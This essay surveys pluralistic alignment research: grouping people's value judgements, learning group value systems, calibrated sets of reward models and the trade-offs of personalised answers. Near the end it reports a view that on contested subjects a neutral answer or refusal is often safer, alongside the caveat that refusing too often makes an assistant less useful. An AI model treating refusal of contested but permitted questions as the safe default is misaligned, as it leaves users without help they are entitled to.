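People resist changes more on values they care about. If a person's judgement is $x_i$ and the importance they give to the value is $\omega_i$, the cost to them of a group judgement x is

$$\left(\frac{x-x_i}{1-\omega_i}\right)^2$$

In the paper's example, four friends rate how safe it is to travel by private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 7. The plain average is 3.5. If all four formed one group, the agreed rating would be about 3.1, because one of the friends who said 3 cares about safety much more than the others.

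The first case study returns to the energy survey in Súdwest-Fryslân, now with 876 participants. The second uses the European Values Study, with one value system for each of 36 countries. Nobody in either survey had stated a limit, so Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues gave everyone the same one, based on the distances between pairs of participants:

| Limit | Groups of Dutch residents | Groups of European countries |
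|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile of the distances | 45 | 11 |
| Median distance | 8 | 2 |
| Upper quartile of the distances | 3 | 1 |
| Largest distance | 1 | not run |

They prefer the eight groups in the Dutch study, which fit people nearly as well as the 45 groups do. The eight groups want quite different policies. One ranks becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole country first among the six options, and another ranks it last. The 45 groups are less informative than their number suggests, because they consist of one large group and many tiny ones, often with a single member and so no agreement between people.

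With the median limit, the European countries divide into a mainly Eastern group (including Italy and Portugal) that leans towards religiosity and a mainly Western group that leans towards permissiveness. The method represents each country by an average, so it puts a secular Italian in the religious group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns more generally that a system can reproduce a country's dominant view and overlook large disagreements within it.

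Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people were much closer to their own group's consensus than to a single consensus for everyone. This is weak evidence for the method, because almost any sensible division into more groups would bring people closer to their group's consensus. A better test would compare the method with ordinary clustering into the same number of groups.

People can also end up further from their original positions than their limits allow, because the rule for links compares only their current positions. Suppose five people start at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale, and each is willing to move 1.5. Each is close enough to the next to form a link, so all five can end up in one group at 2, even though the first and last have to move 2 to get there. A system meant to respect people's limits should check the final agreement against each person's original position.

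### Learning the groups' values from their choices

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that infers people's value systems from comparisons of behaviour, since few people could write theirs down as numbers. Each person says which of two courses of action they prefer overall, and which better serves each value. From these answers, the algorithm learns one set of scores, shared by everyone, for how well each action serves each value. It also sorts people into groups and learns how much weight each group gives each value. To do this, it alternates between assigning people to the group whose weights best predict their choices and improving the scores and weights. At the same time, it learns how to act for each group and collects comparisons of the behaviour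 it is learning.

Two measures describe the result. Representativeness is the average share of people's comparisons that their group's value system reproduces. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups differ. For the eleven users, A≻B≻C alone has a representativeness of 70%. Adding B≻C≻A raises it to 100% and gives a conciseness of 67%. Adding B≻A≻C as well would halve the conciseness without representing anyone better. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), which introduced the measures, notes that aiming for conciseness tends to reduce the number of groups.

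Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues ran two tests of the algorithm on simulated agents. In one, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives no matter what. In the other, 28 car users weighed reaching their destination, safety and comfort. The algorithm reproduced 97% of the firefighters' choices and 91% of the car users'. A version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons reproduced 92% and 77%.

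The difference in behaviour was much larger. The fixed-data version learned to act incompetently in both tests, even though it predicted most of the firefighters' choices. Describing a group's preferences well is therefore not enough to act on its behalf. The groups could also be hard to tell apart. In the firefighter test, the two most similar groups differed on only about 5% of comparisons.

The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much it matters to them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a field where this holds. It would not hold for Dina and Emil, who disagreed about whether warnings make people safer.

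### Reward models that reproduce the split

These approaches need to know which comparisons came from the same person, and many training datasets don't record it. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, do without it. They train several reward models and give each a weight $\alpha_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every two answers y and z,

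$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(y)>r_j(z)] = P(y\succ z)$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if reward model j scores y above z and 0 otherwise, and P(y≻z) is the share of annotators who prefer y. For the eleven users, one reward model that ranks A≻B≻C with weight 6/11 and another that ranks B≻C≻A with weight 5/11 reproduce all three votes exactly.

Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for one prompt with known vote shares, but a small set can come close. If a developer could pick k annotators at random and copy each one's preferences in a separate reward model, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 reward models, the error would typically be within about ten percentage points, however large the population.

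Halpern and colleagues train the models one after another, each on the errors that the earlier ones leave. On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single model could. That comparison assumes that a single reward model predicts everyone will prefer its higher-scoring answer. However, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict that 55% of people will prefer an answer, so having several models helps less with predicting votes than with providing several coherent rankings to act on.

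Those rankings, like the average user, may not match anyone's preferences, because different populations can produce the same pairwise votes, as the two tied populations did. Two equally weighted reward models that rank B≻A≻C and C≻A≻B would be perfectly calibrated for a population split evenly between A≻B≻C and C≻B≻A, although nobody in it holds either order. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to find a set of rankings that fits the votes.

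They also show that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often without losing much calibration. This filter guards against extreme views, but it measures only how unpopular a view is. A 2% minority that disagreed with everyone else about every pair would be filtered out, however reasonable its preferences were.

### Three ways to use several rankings

A developer with several reward models can train a version of the assistant on each. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing the user answers from several versions, merging those answers into one, choosing the version that matches the user, or picking a version at random according to the weights.

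Showing several answers works well when a user asks an open question and wants to see the range of opinion. It works less well for the eleven users, because anyone who sees both the direct answer and the answer with warnings still sees the warnings.

Matching gives all eleven their favourite if the system correctly identifies what each person prefers, which calibration doesn't ensure. Wu and Bodhwani give an example of two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps the groups still correctly predicts that 50% prefer A overall, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. This error is harmless if the system answers at random, but a system that matches answers to groups would give most people the answer they like less.

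With random choice, a user would get their favourite 50.4% of the time on average, compared with 54.5% if everyone always got a direct answer. Halpern and colleagues recommend this method mainly for creative work, where variety is useful in itself, but it is of little use for medical advice.

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested similar approaches on health questions without training separate models. The system selects the six most relevant values from a list of 31. It then shifts the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing) towards each value in turn, producing six comments to combine. When the aim was to cover a range of views, the final answers reflected 31% to 44% of the values that the benchmark counted as relevant, depending on the model, compared with 19% to 39% for the unmodified models. This is an improvement, but a user would be mistaken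 to take such an answer for the full range of opinion.

### The case for personal answers

The most fine-grained approach learns each user's preferences instead of each group's. Gârbacea's main example is similar to the health question. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer caveats, training on the combined data favours directness and gives the 40% a worse assistant. A personalised assistant could serve them better without making answers worse for the majority. Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15% to 30% better than non-personalised ones on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text.

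Cost is no longer a strong objection to keeping several rankings. A developer can store each user's preferences as a small add-on to a shared model, and one graphics processor can serve thousands of these add-ons. In their later survey, Halpern and colleagues describe methods that represent each user as a mixture of a few common reward patterns, so a handful of comparisons is enough to estimate a new user's mixture.

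A more serious objection is that a detailed profile of a person shows which arguments are likely to persuade them. Gârbacea replies that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also a form of manipulation. This reply is unconvincing because an assistant that treats everyone alike can't choose the appeal most likely to persuade one particular user, though it may suit some people badly.

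Personalisation may also entrench what people already think, since users may have less reason to reconsider their preferences if the assistant always satisfies them. Suppose the six and the five differ because they have read different accounts of how often the treatment does harm. An assistant that gives each group its preferred answer leaves at least one group misinformed, and neither learns that the other disagrees. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward models small partly for this reason.

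Combined preferences have the opposite problem. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by almost 70%. The proposed remedy is to personalise within limits while still showing users other views. Many users may want this, since people can prefer agreeable answers and still not want to see only views like their own.

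Gârbacea would let users choose style, tone, length and technical level freely, and would require safeguards for questions of value. Accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm would be the same for everyone. This line is hard to draw in the health question. The six should be able to switch off a reminder that everyone is different, which is a matter of style, but not a warning that the treatment is dangerous with a common painkiller, which is safety-critical. Both count as "warnings" in the users' rankings, so a designer has to check the content of each warning before deciding who may refuse it.

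### When one answer must serve everyone

Some decisions can't vary by user. A hiring committee appoints one candidate, and an assistant in a group chat posts one reply that everybody reads. Súdwest-Fryslân can't adopt eight energy policies, although Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that different areas could have different ones if like-minded people live near each other. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences is useful when a system has to choose one action. In these cases, separate rankings can still show who loses from the decision. A group that decides repeatedly can use them to make sure the same people don't lose every time.

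Another reason for a common rule is that an answer can affect people other than the user. If one of the six asks about a treatment for an elderly parent, the parent bears the risk of an answer without warnings, so the user's preference for such answers isn't enough to decide how much risk the parent should run. The same applies to advice about antibiotics, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect others.

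Halpern and colleagues think that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than reproducing the population's split in opinion. They add that an answer can seem neutral but contain a hidden bias, and that an assistant that refuses too often is not very useful.

The limits of personalisation also have to be the same for everyone. Gârbacea wants people to set them through open deliberation, with a way to challenge the outcome, as legal systems do. Suppose the eleven users agree that anyone may switch off general reminders but nobody may switch off warnings about dangerous drug combinations. Each user can then have a different assistant, but the group has still made one decision that applies to all of them.
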